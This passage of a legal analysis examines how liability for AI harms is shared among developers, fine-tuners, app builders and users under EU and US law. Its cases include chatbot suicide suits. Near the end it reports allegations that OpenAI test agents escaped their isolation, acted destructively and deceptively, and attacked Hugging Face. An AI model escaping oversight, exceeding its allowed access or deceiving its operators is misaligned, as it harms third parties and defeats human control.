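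The comparison also leaves open whose agent the software is. Schneier mentions a plan by Visa and OpenAI for personal agents that make purchases, and asks whether Visa will take responsibility for a purchase the customer didn't want. But the customer might be the one who deploys the agent, by sending it shopping. In the leaflet case, both the pharmacy and the app builder use the leaflet maker in their businesses. If the law treated the software as the pharmacy's employee, the pharmacy would be liable for the software's mistakes even though it couldn't retrain the software or even read its instructions.

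*Mobley v. Workday* concerns a supplier in the app builder's position. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and was rejected each time. He sued Workday, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. American employment laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer, and in July 2024 a federal court in California ruled that Workday could be an agent. Mobley alleged that the employers had delegated part of the hiring decision to Workday by letting its software recommend some candidates and reject others. The court rejected the separate argument that Workday was an employment agency.

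In May 2025, the court let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided that Workday had discriminated against anyone. The case also reverses employers' liability, because Mobley wants the agent itself to pay for what it did on the employers' behalf. The court relied on the job that employers had given Workday, not on the fees they paid it. On that reasoning, a company that supplies a spreadsheet wouldn't become the employers' agent, however much it charged.

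### Dividing the leaflet's revenue

Suppose the pharmacy sells 10,000 leaflets for $1 each. It pays the app builder $300, the app builder pays $60 of that to the fine-tuner, and the fine-tuner pays $20 of its share to the developer. The child's injury costs $500,000. A pure benefit test might divide this loss in proportion to the revenue each company keeps, or to its profit. The table assumes that the pharmacy spends another $9,600 on printing and staff, and that the other companies have no further costs.

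| Layer | Revenue kept | Share of the loss by revenue | Share of the loss by profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (the pharmacy) | $9,700 | $485,000 | $125,000 |
| App builder | $240 | $12,000 | $300,000 |
| Fine-tuner | $40 | $2,000 | $50,000 |
| Developer | $20 | $1,000 | $25,000 |

Changing the measure moves most of the loss from the pharmacy to the app builder, although nobody has behaved differently. Profit is probably the fairer measure of gain, but it is easier to manipulate, and a developer that spends more than it earns would owe nothing.

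The result also depends on how broadly a court defines the activity. The developer earned $20 from these leaflets but might earn millions from medical software in general. Much the same question arose in Sony v. Cox, about whether to count the gain from the whole business or only from the harmful part.

Neither column matches each party's power to prevent the harm. If the fine-tuner's medical texts contained the wrong dose, the fine-tuner could have prevented the injury by correcting them, yet it kept only $40. The parents and anyone who lent money to the companies also benefit from the leaflet, but no sensible rule would make all of them pay.

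Payment companies can profit from infringement without controlling it. In *Perfect 10 v. Visa* (2007), credit-card companies had processed payments for websites selling stolen photographs and earned money from the sales. A federal appeals court held, with one of three judges dissenting, that the card companies were not vicariously liable because they lacked the right and ability to control the infringement. If direct profit had been enough for liability, they would almost certainly have lost.

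By contrast, a developer that publishes its model's parameters for free may earn nothing from a leaflet made with them, though it may gain a reputation or later sell other services. Courts can count such future gains, as they did with Napster. But Napster ran a central index and could exclude users, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can't stop the pharmacist from using a copy on the pharmacy's own computer. The developer would therefore probably escape vicarious liability, even if the free model had brought it fame and a lot of other business.

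## European product and AI law: who made the product and who changed it

Under EU product law, a company can be liable for the wrong dose even if it earned nothing from the leaflet. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, places liability on whoever made a defective product, made a defective part of it or substantially changed it. Member states must apply it to products that first reach the market on or after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so the child's family would only have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

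The EU AI Act separately assigns safety duties to some of the same companies. Whether a company has breached those duties does not by itself determine whether it owes the child compensation.

### When software is a product

The 1985 directive defined a product as any movable item, plus electricity, which left it unclear whether software qualified. The new directive explicitly includes software. In the preamble, the European Union gives AI systems as an example and adds that it doesn't matter whether customers install the software or use it over the internet. The leaflet maker is therefore a product even if the pharmacist never receives a copy of the software.

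The directive does not cover services, and software that runs on a company's servers is hard to classify as a product or a service. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) proposes asking who mainly uses the software. Someone who drives their own car is using a product, while someone who takes a taxi is receiving a service. The institute, a non-profit association of lawyers, looks at who chose the software, who decides when to run it, who enters the prompts and who first checks the result. The pharmacist does all four with the leaflet maker, which points to a product. If the pharmacist instead emailed a request to the app builder, whose staff generated and checked the leaflet, the pharmacist would be buying a service.

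A company that builds software for its own use can still be liable as its manufacturer. In *Veedfald* (2001), the EU's Court of Justice applied the old directive to a fluid made by one hospital and used by another under the same authority. By the same reasoning, a pharmacy chain that built its own leaflet maker could be liable for it, while a pharmacy that bought one would not be. The institute warns that the court might not extend *Veedfald* to software that is closely interwoven with a service.

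### Manufacturers and makers of components

A manufacturer is anyone who develops or produces a product, has someone else design or make it, or presents themselves as its maker by putting their name or trademark on it. The app builder is the manufacturer of the leaflet maker. If a pharmacy chain licensed the software and offered it to independent pharmacies under its own name, the chain would be a manufacturer too, even though it wrote no code.

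A component is any item, tangible or not, that a product contains or connects to. It can be a "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product can't perform one of its functions, such as the traffic data in a navigation system. The leaflet maker can't write anything without a model, so the model is probably a component even if it stays on the developer's servers and the app builder only sends it requests.

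The app builder is liable for any defective component it built into its product. The component's maker is also liable if the component made the whole product defective. Their liability is joint and several. No company can use its terms of service to limit what it owes the child.

A claim is harder to make against the developer than against the app builder. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable uses. People can expect a tool sold for making medicine leaflets to state doses correctly. It is less clear what they can expect from a general model that its developer never offered for this purpose. However, any developer can foresee that people will ask about medicines.

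If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, as many developers are, the family can also claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. A distributor is liable only if it fails to identify one of these companies, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

### Control after the sale

A software maker can keep control of its product after the sale, which the maker of a kettle usually can't, and the European Union's definition of "manufacturer's control" reflects this. A manufacturer has control if it carries out, authorises or consents to the addition of a component or a modification of the product. It also has control if it can supply software updates, directly or through someone else.

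Control matters because a manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, a related service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. Suppose the leaflet maker gave correct doses when it launched in January. In March the developer updated its hosted model, which then began to confuse milligrams with millilitres. Neither company can rely on the later date, because the app builder built the model into its product and the developer supplied the update.

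A developer that publishes its model's parameters can release a corrected version but cannot install it on anyone else's machine. Whether this counts as the ability to supply updates is debatable. The preamble suggests a lenient reading, since a manufacturer isn't liable for harm caused by an owner's failure to install a security update.

A manufacturer does not consent to an addition just by making it technically possible or failing to forbid it. If the pharmacist connected a dose calculator that the app builder had never approved, the calculator's maker would be the more likely defendant.

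### When a change makes someone a manufacturer

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others or puts it into commercial use, is treated as a manufacturer. If product safety law already has a threshold for what counts as substantial, that threshold applies. Otherwise, the change must meet two conditions:

- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
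- It alters the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

Training a general model to write dosing instructions could easily meet the second condition, but it would not meet the first if the developer had foreseen medical fine-tuning in its risk assessment.

If the developer licensed the fine-tuning, however, the change was within the developer's control, so the fine-tuner is not liable as a modifier. It can still be liable as the maker of a component, the medical model. The developer, having consented, can't argue in its defence that the fine-tuner introduced the defect later. Many open-weight licences expressly allow anyone to adapt the model, which looks more like consent than a mere failure to forbid. If so, a developer would be liable for dangerous changes made by companies it had never heard of, and a court may well hesitate to go that far.

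Updates and continuous learning can also count as substantial modifications. The law then treats the changed product as a new one, supplied on the date of the change. A leaflet maker launched in 2025 falls under the old directive, but a substantial update in 2027 could bring it under the new one.

### The defences

A component maker is not liable if it proves the defect is due to the design of the finished product, or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. If the app builder's one-page limit made the model leave out the table of doses, the developer and the fine-tuner would have a good defence.

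A modifier is not liable if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect. This rule makes sense for a refurbished machine with a new motor and old brakes. It is harder to apply to a neural network, because fine-tuning often changes parameters throughout the model and no separate part handles a given subject, such as doses. A comparison with the original model could be persuasive evidence about the cause of the defect, but a court would have to interpret "part" broadly to accept the defence.

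Any of the companies can try to prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not what the company knew. This defence looks weak for wrong doses, since models are widely known to invent plausible numbers.

The pharmacist's failure to check the dose doesn't reduce what the companies owe the child. A court can reduce compensation if the injured person, or someone they are responsible for, was at fault, but the pharmacist is neither.

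| Layer | Likely position under the directive | Most promising defence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Maker of a component, the base model | The app builder's design caused the defect, or someone introduced it later without the developer's consent |
| Fine-tuner | Maker of a component, or modifier of the base model | The app builder's design caused the defect, or the original model already had it |
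| App builder | Manufacturer of the leaflet maker | The leaflet maker was as safe as the public could expect |
| User (the pharmacy) | Usually outside the directive | Reasonable care, in a negligence claim under national law |

### Evidence and presumptions

The family has a printed leaflet, while the companies have the logs, instructions and test results. Under EU disclosure rules, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can get a court to order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate. Judges can protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present technical evidence in an understandable form.

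The duty to disclose applies to defendants. If the family sued only the app builder, they might get its hidden instructions but not the developer's training records. The app builder may not have those records, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

A court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant withholds evidence it should disclose, if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The preamble gives the example of an exploding glass bottle. A leaflet that tells parents to give ten times the correct dose might count as an obvious malfunction, but one that rounds a dose up slightly probably would not.

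If the family establishes a defect and the injury is typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the injury. An overdose after a leaflet overstated the dose is a clear example.

A further presumption applies to technically complex cases. If the family still faces excessive difficulty proving its case after disclosure, it needs to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely, and does not have to explain how the model works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with logs showing that the pharmacist typed the wrong number into the leaflet after the software had produced the right one.

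### Which losses count, and the exception for open-source software

Only natural persons can recover compensation under the directive. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that the victim doesn't use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use for work. It also covers pain and suffering if national law allows compensation for them.

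The directive therefore covers the child's injury but not the illustrator's lost licence fee, which is a purely financial loss. The pharmacy can't use the directive to recover the cost of pulping its leaflets. Discrimination or a breach of privacy isn't enough by itself for a claim under the directive, although other laws may allow one.

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If a hobbyist publishes a medical fine-tune on Hugging Face and an app builder uses it, the app builder, not the hobbyist, is liable under the directive for the hobbyist's mistakes.

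This exception may not protect large companies that publish models. The directive covers products supplied free of charge in the course of business, which could include a model published to attract customers to paid services. The European Union describes open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute. Many open-weight models come without their training code or with restrictions on their use, so they may not meet that description.

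### Is the wrong dose a defect or only information?

The most serious obstacle to the family's claim is a case about incorrect health advice in a newspaper. On 31 December 2016, an Austrian newspaper column recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction.

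In *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected strict liability under the old directive for harm from advice printed in a newspaper. The court reasoned that the advice was a service and the newspaper was only its medium. Whether a newspaper is defective depends on its own characteristics, and the advice concerned the use of something else. The reader could still bring other claims, such as negligence.

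A wrong dose in a printed leaflet looks very similar, and the new directive's preamble confirms that information is not a product. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, AI companies might argue that a model's harmful output is likewise only information. One could reply that *Krone* concerned a whole product, not a component, and that a model could be a related service, like the traffic data in a navigation system.

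The European Law Institute gives a better answer by separating information that software only displays from information that it generates. Its examples adapt the horseradish case. If a platform shows a user's post containing the typing error, the platform is in the same position as the newspaper. If the platform's AI system writes the recipe from several sources and gets the time wrong, the system's own functioning caused the injury and the platform is liable. The platform is also liable if its system was wrongly trained to prefer recipes with the longest treatment times, even though other people wrote the recipes.

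On this view, the wrong dose in the leaflet is a defect in the software if the model generated it or garbled a correct official document. It is mere information if the leaflet maker retrieved an official document that already contained the mistake and displayed it unchanged.

The institute's distinction is probably right, although it seems odd that the child should have a strict liability claim only because a machine wrote the page. The parents never used any software and read a printed page, just as the newspaper's reader did. But the app builder sold a machine for producing medicine leaflets, and a tendency to produce wrong doses is a characteristic of that machine that the app builder could have tested for before launch. A newspaper's paper and ink have no comparable tendency. The institute's view does not bind the Court of Justice, which has yet to rule on the question.

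Even if the dose is not mere information, the family has more to prove. The institute points out that some errors in software are unavoidable and that the public can't expect absolute safety. A court would have to decide how often, if ever, a leaflet maker may get a dose wrong. A warning to check every dose would not by itself make an otherwise defective product safe, particularly as the app builder can foresee that busy pharmacists will sometimes skim.

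The pharmacist and the parents also chose to rely on the text. National law determines whether such a choice breaks the chain of causation between the software and the injury, so the answer could differ between two countries that apply the same directive.

### The state of national laws

An EU directive requires member states to change their own laws, and most were late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished changing theirs. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

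Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). A press release from the governing coalition reported the next day that the law had passed (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

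Families in countries that miss the deadline will be worse off, because an individual generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. The old national law therefore continues to apply, though judges must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can. Families might instead have to sue the state for its delay.

The directive is supposed to produce the same level of protection everywhere, but *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) describes some differences. Finland's draft omits the defence based on the state of scientific knowledge. Denmark's would let courts order a defendant to compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's would not. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording for the presumption in complex cases,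 which may conflict with the directive.

### The AI Act's separate duties

The AI Act places most duties on the "provider" of an AI system, which for the leaflet maker is the app builder. The strictest apply to high-risk systems, which include, for example, software that screens job applicants. Under Article 25, as adopted in 2024, another business becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three ways:

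- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A tool that only writes leaflets is probably not high-risk. But if a hospital adapted it to decide which emergency patients to treat first, that change of purpose would make the hospital a provider. The original provider would lose that role for the adapted system. It would still have to cooperate with the hospital and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

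General-purpose models have their own rules. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies such a model in principle becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the additional training used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. A company that becomes a provider this way has duties only for its modification.

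Amendments in 2026 scaled back the AI Act and delayed a core part of it, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The delay affects the duties for high-risk systems, so becoming a provider under Article 25 has fewer immediate consequences than it would have had under the original timetable. The duties for general-purpose models already apply. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with powers ranging from requests for information to fines, according to Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

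### A small fine-tune with a large effect

Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Suppose the developer's model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its training took about 6 × 10²³ operations, so the Commission's marker is a third of that, or 2 × 10²³.

The fine-tuner now trains the model on 20,000 old medicine leaflets averaging 500 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. This takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, one millionth of the original training. The fine-tuner would need more than 3 trillion tokens of medical text to reach the marker.

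Suppose many of those leaflets describe a discontinued children's syrup that was half as strong as the current one. The model learns the old syrup's volumes, so every leaflet it writes about the current syrup doubles the dose. The fine-tuner has created a serious hazard, but because it stayed far below the marker, it would normally have none of the duties of a general-purpose model provider.

Computation is easy to count, and a low threshold would burden thousands of small firms that make harmless changes. But a company could exceed the threshold by training a model to write better Finnish, because computation measures the effort that went into a modification and is a poor guide to its danger.

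Product liability does not depend on the marker. The fine-tuner could be liable to the child as the maker of a defective component or, if the developer had not consented, as someone who substantially modified the model. A defendant would have only a weak argument that the marker is the product safety threshold to which the directive refers, because the guidelines are not binding and address who has a provider's duties, not which changes make a product unsafe.

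A developer can also break the AI Act in a way that does not help the child's family claim compensation. It must publish a summary of its training content, and the AI Office can fine it for failing to do so, but that failure would not support the family's claim because the summary isn't meant to prevent overdoses. If a company breaches a safety requirement that is meant to prevent the injury, a court must presume that the product was defective. The family still has to connect the defect to the injury, and the company can rebut the presumption. Fines under the AI Act go to public funds, so the family can receive money only through the compensation claim.

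### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022, alongside its proposal to revise product liability law. The directive would have given claimants easier access to evidence and a lighter burden of proof in fault-based claims, which national laws govern. It would have helped the child's family in a negligence claim against the pharmacy. Hacker (2022), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, criticised the two proposals together as a "half-hearted approach". The Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

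The European Parliament debated a replacement on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the law back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people call it dangerous junk and hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a new act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Stanciuc links the debate to an incident that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

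Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook and that Europe needs less regulation. Henna Virkkunen, who heads the Commission's technology policy, has also said that the Act is sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. But the centre-right is not united on enforcement. Axel Voss, a German member of the group, has criticised the Commission for failing to keep pace with AI, according to Uuk's account in Jahangir.

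The Product Liability Directive already treats software like a charger when it injures someone, so Van Sparrentak's charger comparison is a weak argument for a new law. Her point about testing is stronger, because the directive applies only to products that have reached the market or entered commercial use. It also compensates only natural persons, so a company like Hugging Face could not claim compensation under it after a break-in. Kokalari's answer doesn't fill that gap, since the AI Act regulates what companies must do and gives victims no general right to compensation. Reviving the 2022 proposal would not give Socialists and Greens all they want, because it would only have made fault easier to prove, and they want AI companies to be liable in the way that manufacturers are.

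## American injury law: defects, components and misuse

In the United States, state law governs most injury claims, and judges have made much of it case by case. If the child lived there, the family could not rely on a statute like the EU's Product Liability Directive, but they could sue for negligence or under product liability law, which can make a manufacturer strictly liable for a defect. Injured people often bring both claims.

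In a product liability claim, a court asks whether the AI system is a product, and whether its design was defective or its warnings inadequate. If a company supplied only part of the system, the court also asks whether that company is liable for harm caused by the whole system. The companies may argue that someone else's later conduct caused the injury, or that someone misused the system in a way they could not have foreseen. The answers can shift blame among developers, fine-tuners, app builders and users.

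### Is the AI system a product?

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and others. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was 14, and mostly talked to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which had trained the model and built the app, along with its founders and Google.

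In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida decided which claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* could continue. A judge must assume at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the order does not establish what any company did.

Character Technologies argued that product liability did not apply because its chatbot was software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Judge Conway let the product claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025) reports her reasoning that the conversations may have harmed Sewell, but the alleged design defects had made them possible.

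The distinction between a product and the ideas in it comes from older cases about publishing. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom guide ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product. The court contrasted the guide with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like a compass. It also suggested that faulty software might be a product. The printed leaflet resembles the mushroom guide, while the leaflet maker is closer to the charts because it is a tool that a pharmacist uses for a technical job.

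A chatbot's design is hard to separate from the ideas it expresses, because the design shows only through the words. The family would do better to complain that the leaflet maker tends to invent doses than that it wrote one false sentence, because the companies could have tested for that tendency and reduced it.

The companies in *Garcia* also argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred every claim, since users have a right to receive what the chatbots write. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could rely on its users' rights. But she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. If a higher court holds that they do, defendants at every layer would have a new defence.

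In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan prefers negligence as the main basis for liability, partly because it covers careless conduct whether or not anyone sold a product. A developer can therefore be liable even if it publishes a model's parameters or uses a model only internally. But an injured person has to prove carelessness, and most of the evidence is inside the company. Ramakrishnan proposes that a case should go to a jury without further proof if a model clearly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect. A leaflet that gives ten times the correct dose would probably qualify, but the proposal is not yet the general rule.

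### Defective designs and inadequate warnings

Many American states ask whether the manufacturer could have adopted a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Suppose the app builder could check every dose against an official database for 2 cents a leaflet, and this would reduce the average harm caused by errors from 20 cents a leaflet to 5. Leaving out a 2-cent check that prevents 15 cents of harm looks unreasonable. Some courts instead ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The family would probably have a strong case under either test.

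Garcia's main objection to the design was that the chatbots imitated people too well. They stuttered, displayed typing dots, and often insisted they were real. Users could create their own characters by supplying a name, a description and a definition, but according to the complaint, these characters still depended mainly on the company's programming and training data. If that is right, a user who writes a few lines of instructions takes over little of the company's responsibility for the design.

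The app builder might argue that it warned pharmacists to check every dose. This argument has some support in American law, because the maker of a prescription drug can usually satisfy its duty to warn by telling the doctor instead of the patient. A court might extend that rule to warnings given to pharmacists. But a warning doesn't generally excuse a danger that the manufacturer could reasonably have designed out, and doing that here would cost only 2 cents a leaflet.

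### Google and the component-parts rule

Google did not sell Character.AI, so Garcia had to explain why Google should be liable. Under Florida law, the maker of a component can be liable for harm from a finished product if the component itself is defective and causes the harm. The maker can also be liable if it takes a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

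Character Technologies' founders had worked at Google on LaMDA, an earlier conversational model. Google refused to release it publicly, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the founders left in November 2021 to start their own company. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI was "invented and initially built at Google" and that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app.

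Conway said it would not be enough that the founders had used similar technology that Google had made public. Garcia had a stronger case because she alleged that Google was closely involved and had supplied cloud services and specialised chips without which the app "wouldn't be a product". Conway contrasted this with a case about a company that had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. The court in that case held that collaborating on the seats did not count as substantially taking part in integrating them into the car, since most components are designed to fit a finished product.

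Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Such a claim requires that the defendant actually knew of the wrongdoing and substantially helped with it. Garcia relied on internal Google research into the dangers of its models, including a concern that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to their output. On the question of help, Conway distinguished a 2023 Supreme Court case about Twitter because Twitter's services were open to everyone, including terrorists, while Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs.

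Google disputed the ruling. ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Google did not "create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it. Conway dismissed only a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

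Garcia agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google before a jury heard the evidence. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed the agreement. The defendants also settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or seek to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

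The order is a trial judge's reading of Florida law and does not bind other courts. Its facts were also unusual, because Google had employed the app builder's founders and hired them back in a $2.7 billion deal in 2024. A developer that offers thousands of customers the same API on the same terms looks more like Twitter or the seat maker. It could still be liable in the first way, which doesn't require involvement in the app. But the family would have to show that the model itself was defective, which is difficult when a general-purpose component is safe in most uses and dangerous in one.

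### Later conduct and foreseeable misuse

A company is not liable for an injury if someone else's later conduct was a superseding cause, which roughly means the conduct was so unforeseeable that the law should no longer attribute the injury to the company. A maker of pharmacy software should expect that pharmacists will sometimes forget to check a dose, so that mistake would not usually excuse the maker. The maker would almost certainly not be liable if the pharmacist deliberately changed a correct dose to hurt the child.

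Manufacturers have to allow for misuse they can reasonably foresee, such as someone standing on a chair to reach a shelf, but they do not have to make a chair safe to use as a ladder on a roof.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about methods. They claim that the product was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings, and that OpenAI was negligent. In October 2025 they amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards for conversations about self-harm before Adam died.

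In November 2025, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. In its answer to the lawsuit, the company blamed, among other things, his misuse and his unauthorised and unforeseeable use of ChatGPT. The terms of use required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. OpenAI also said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

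OpenAI can't easily use its terms of use to show that this misuse was unforeseeable, because a company that prohibits a particular use has evidently thought of it. The terms might help OpenAI argue that it took reasonable steps against a known danger, though the repeated referrals to help are better evidence of that. The Raines can answer that a system that detected the danger 100 times could also have ended the conversation. The dispute is then about whether the design was reasonable, which is harder to decide than whether Adam broke a rule.

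Ramakrishnan (2026) cites a ruling from *Garcia* but only the complaint from *Raine*. *Garcia* settled before a jury could consider both the design and the misuse defence, but a jury could do so in the Raines' case if it goes to trial.

### *California v. OpenAI*: harm without a customer

In *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed on 16 November 2026, the state sued OpenAI over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. No app builder or user came between the developer and the harm. About 700 agents took part, according to the complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

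The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could take destructive and deceptive actions to complete a task, removed their safeguards for testing, and then ran the tests in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI allegedly missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and, by its own account, learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

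OpenAI acknowledged in an August report that experimental models had bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet. It said it was building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring. The attorney general has not yet proved the allegations.

*Law at the Speed of AI* says that legal foreseeability depends on the general kind of harm, not the precise way it came about. This weakens the argument that nobody could have predicted what a company's agents would do. A company that knows its agents are good at hacking and sometimes ignore limits can foresee an intrusion, even if it can't foresee the target. Likewise, the developer in the leaflet case could have predicted that its model would sometimes get doses wrong, even though it couldn't have predicted this particular dose.

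The state's lawsuit alleges unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and a public nuisance (an interference with rights that a community shares), not product liability. It seeks orders requiring OpenAI to change its conduct, civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, restitution, and any profits from the violations. These claims suit harm from internal testing, since OpenAI had not sold the experimental models to anyone. They would help the injured child's family less, because the family needs compensation for a particular injury.

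### Section 230 and text the service writes itself

OpenAI also invoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act against the Raines. This 1996 law prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a wrong dose on a forum, the forum's owner is normally immune.

Section 230 immunity does not cover information that the service itself is even partly responsible for creating or developing. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a service loses the immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. A model that composes a dosing instruction seems to do that. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI falls outside the protection when it generates new content, rather than just selecting or analysing other people's.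 His remark is only an indication, because the court decided that case without ruling on Section 230.

A developer can reply that its model draws on other people's writing and responds to the user's request. This argument is persuasive if the system repeats a source word for word. For example, if the leaflet maker retrieved an official document with a wrong dose and displayed it unchanged online, the app builder would have a serious claim to immunity. The claim becomes very weak once the model writes a new sentence, because no one else provided it.

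The app builder could argue that the developer is the "someone else" because the developer's model wrote the dose. If a court agreed, Section 230 would protect the app builder but not the developer. But the app builder chose the model and wrote hidden instructions for every leaflet, so it probably helped to develop the content. An app builder that passed on the model's answers without adding any instructions would have a better case.

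The immunity also covers only claims that treat the service as a publisher. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving, because their claim concerned the app's design rather than anyone's message. A claim that the leaflet maker should have checked its doses could similarly avoid Section 230.

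### What legislators would change

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new kind of liability, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or show that another party was at fault. The app builder could still argue, for example, that the fine-tuner made the model dangerous.

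The federal AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let injured people bring product liability claims under federal law. Developers would be liable for unreasonable designs and inadequate warnings, among other things. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or dangerously misused it. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. A critic in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that this bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy.

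Hawley returned to the subject after the Hugging Face attack, arguing at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that people who recklessly make an AI agent should be responsible for the damage it does, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders, and recommended strict liability for developers. Other Republicans on the subcommittee mostly stressed the need to keep up with China.

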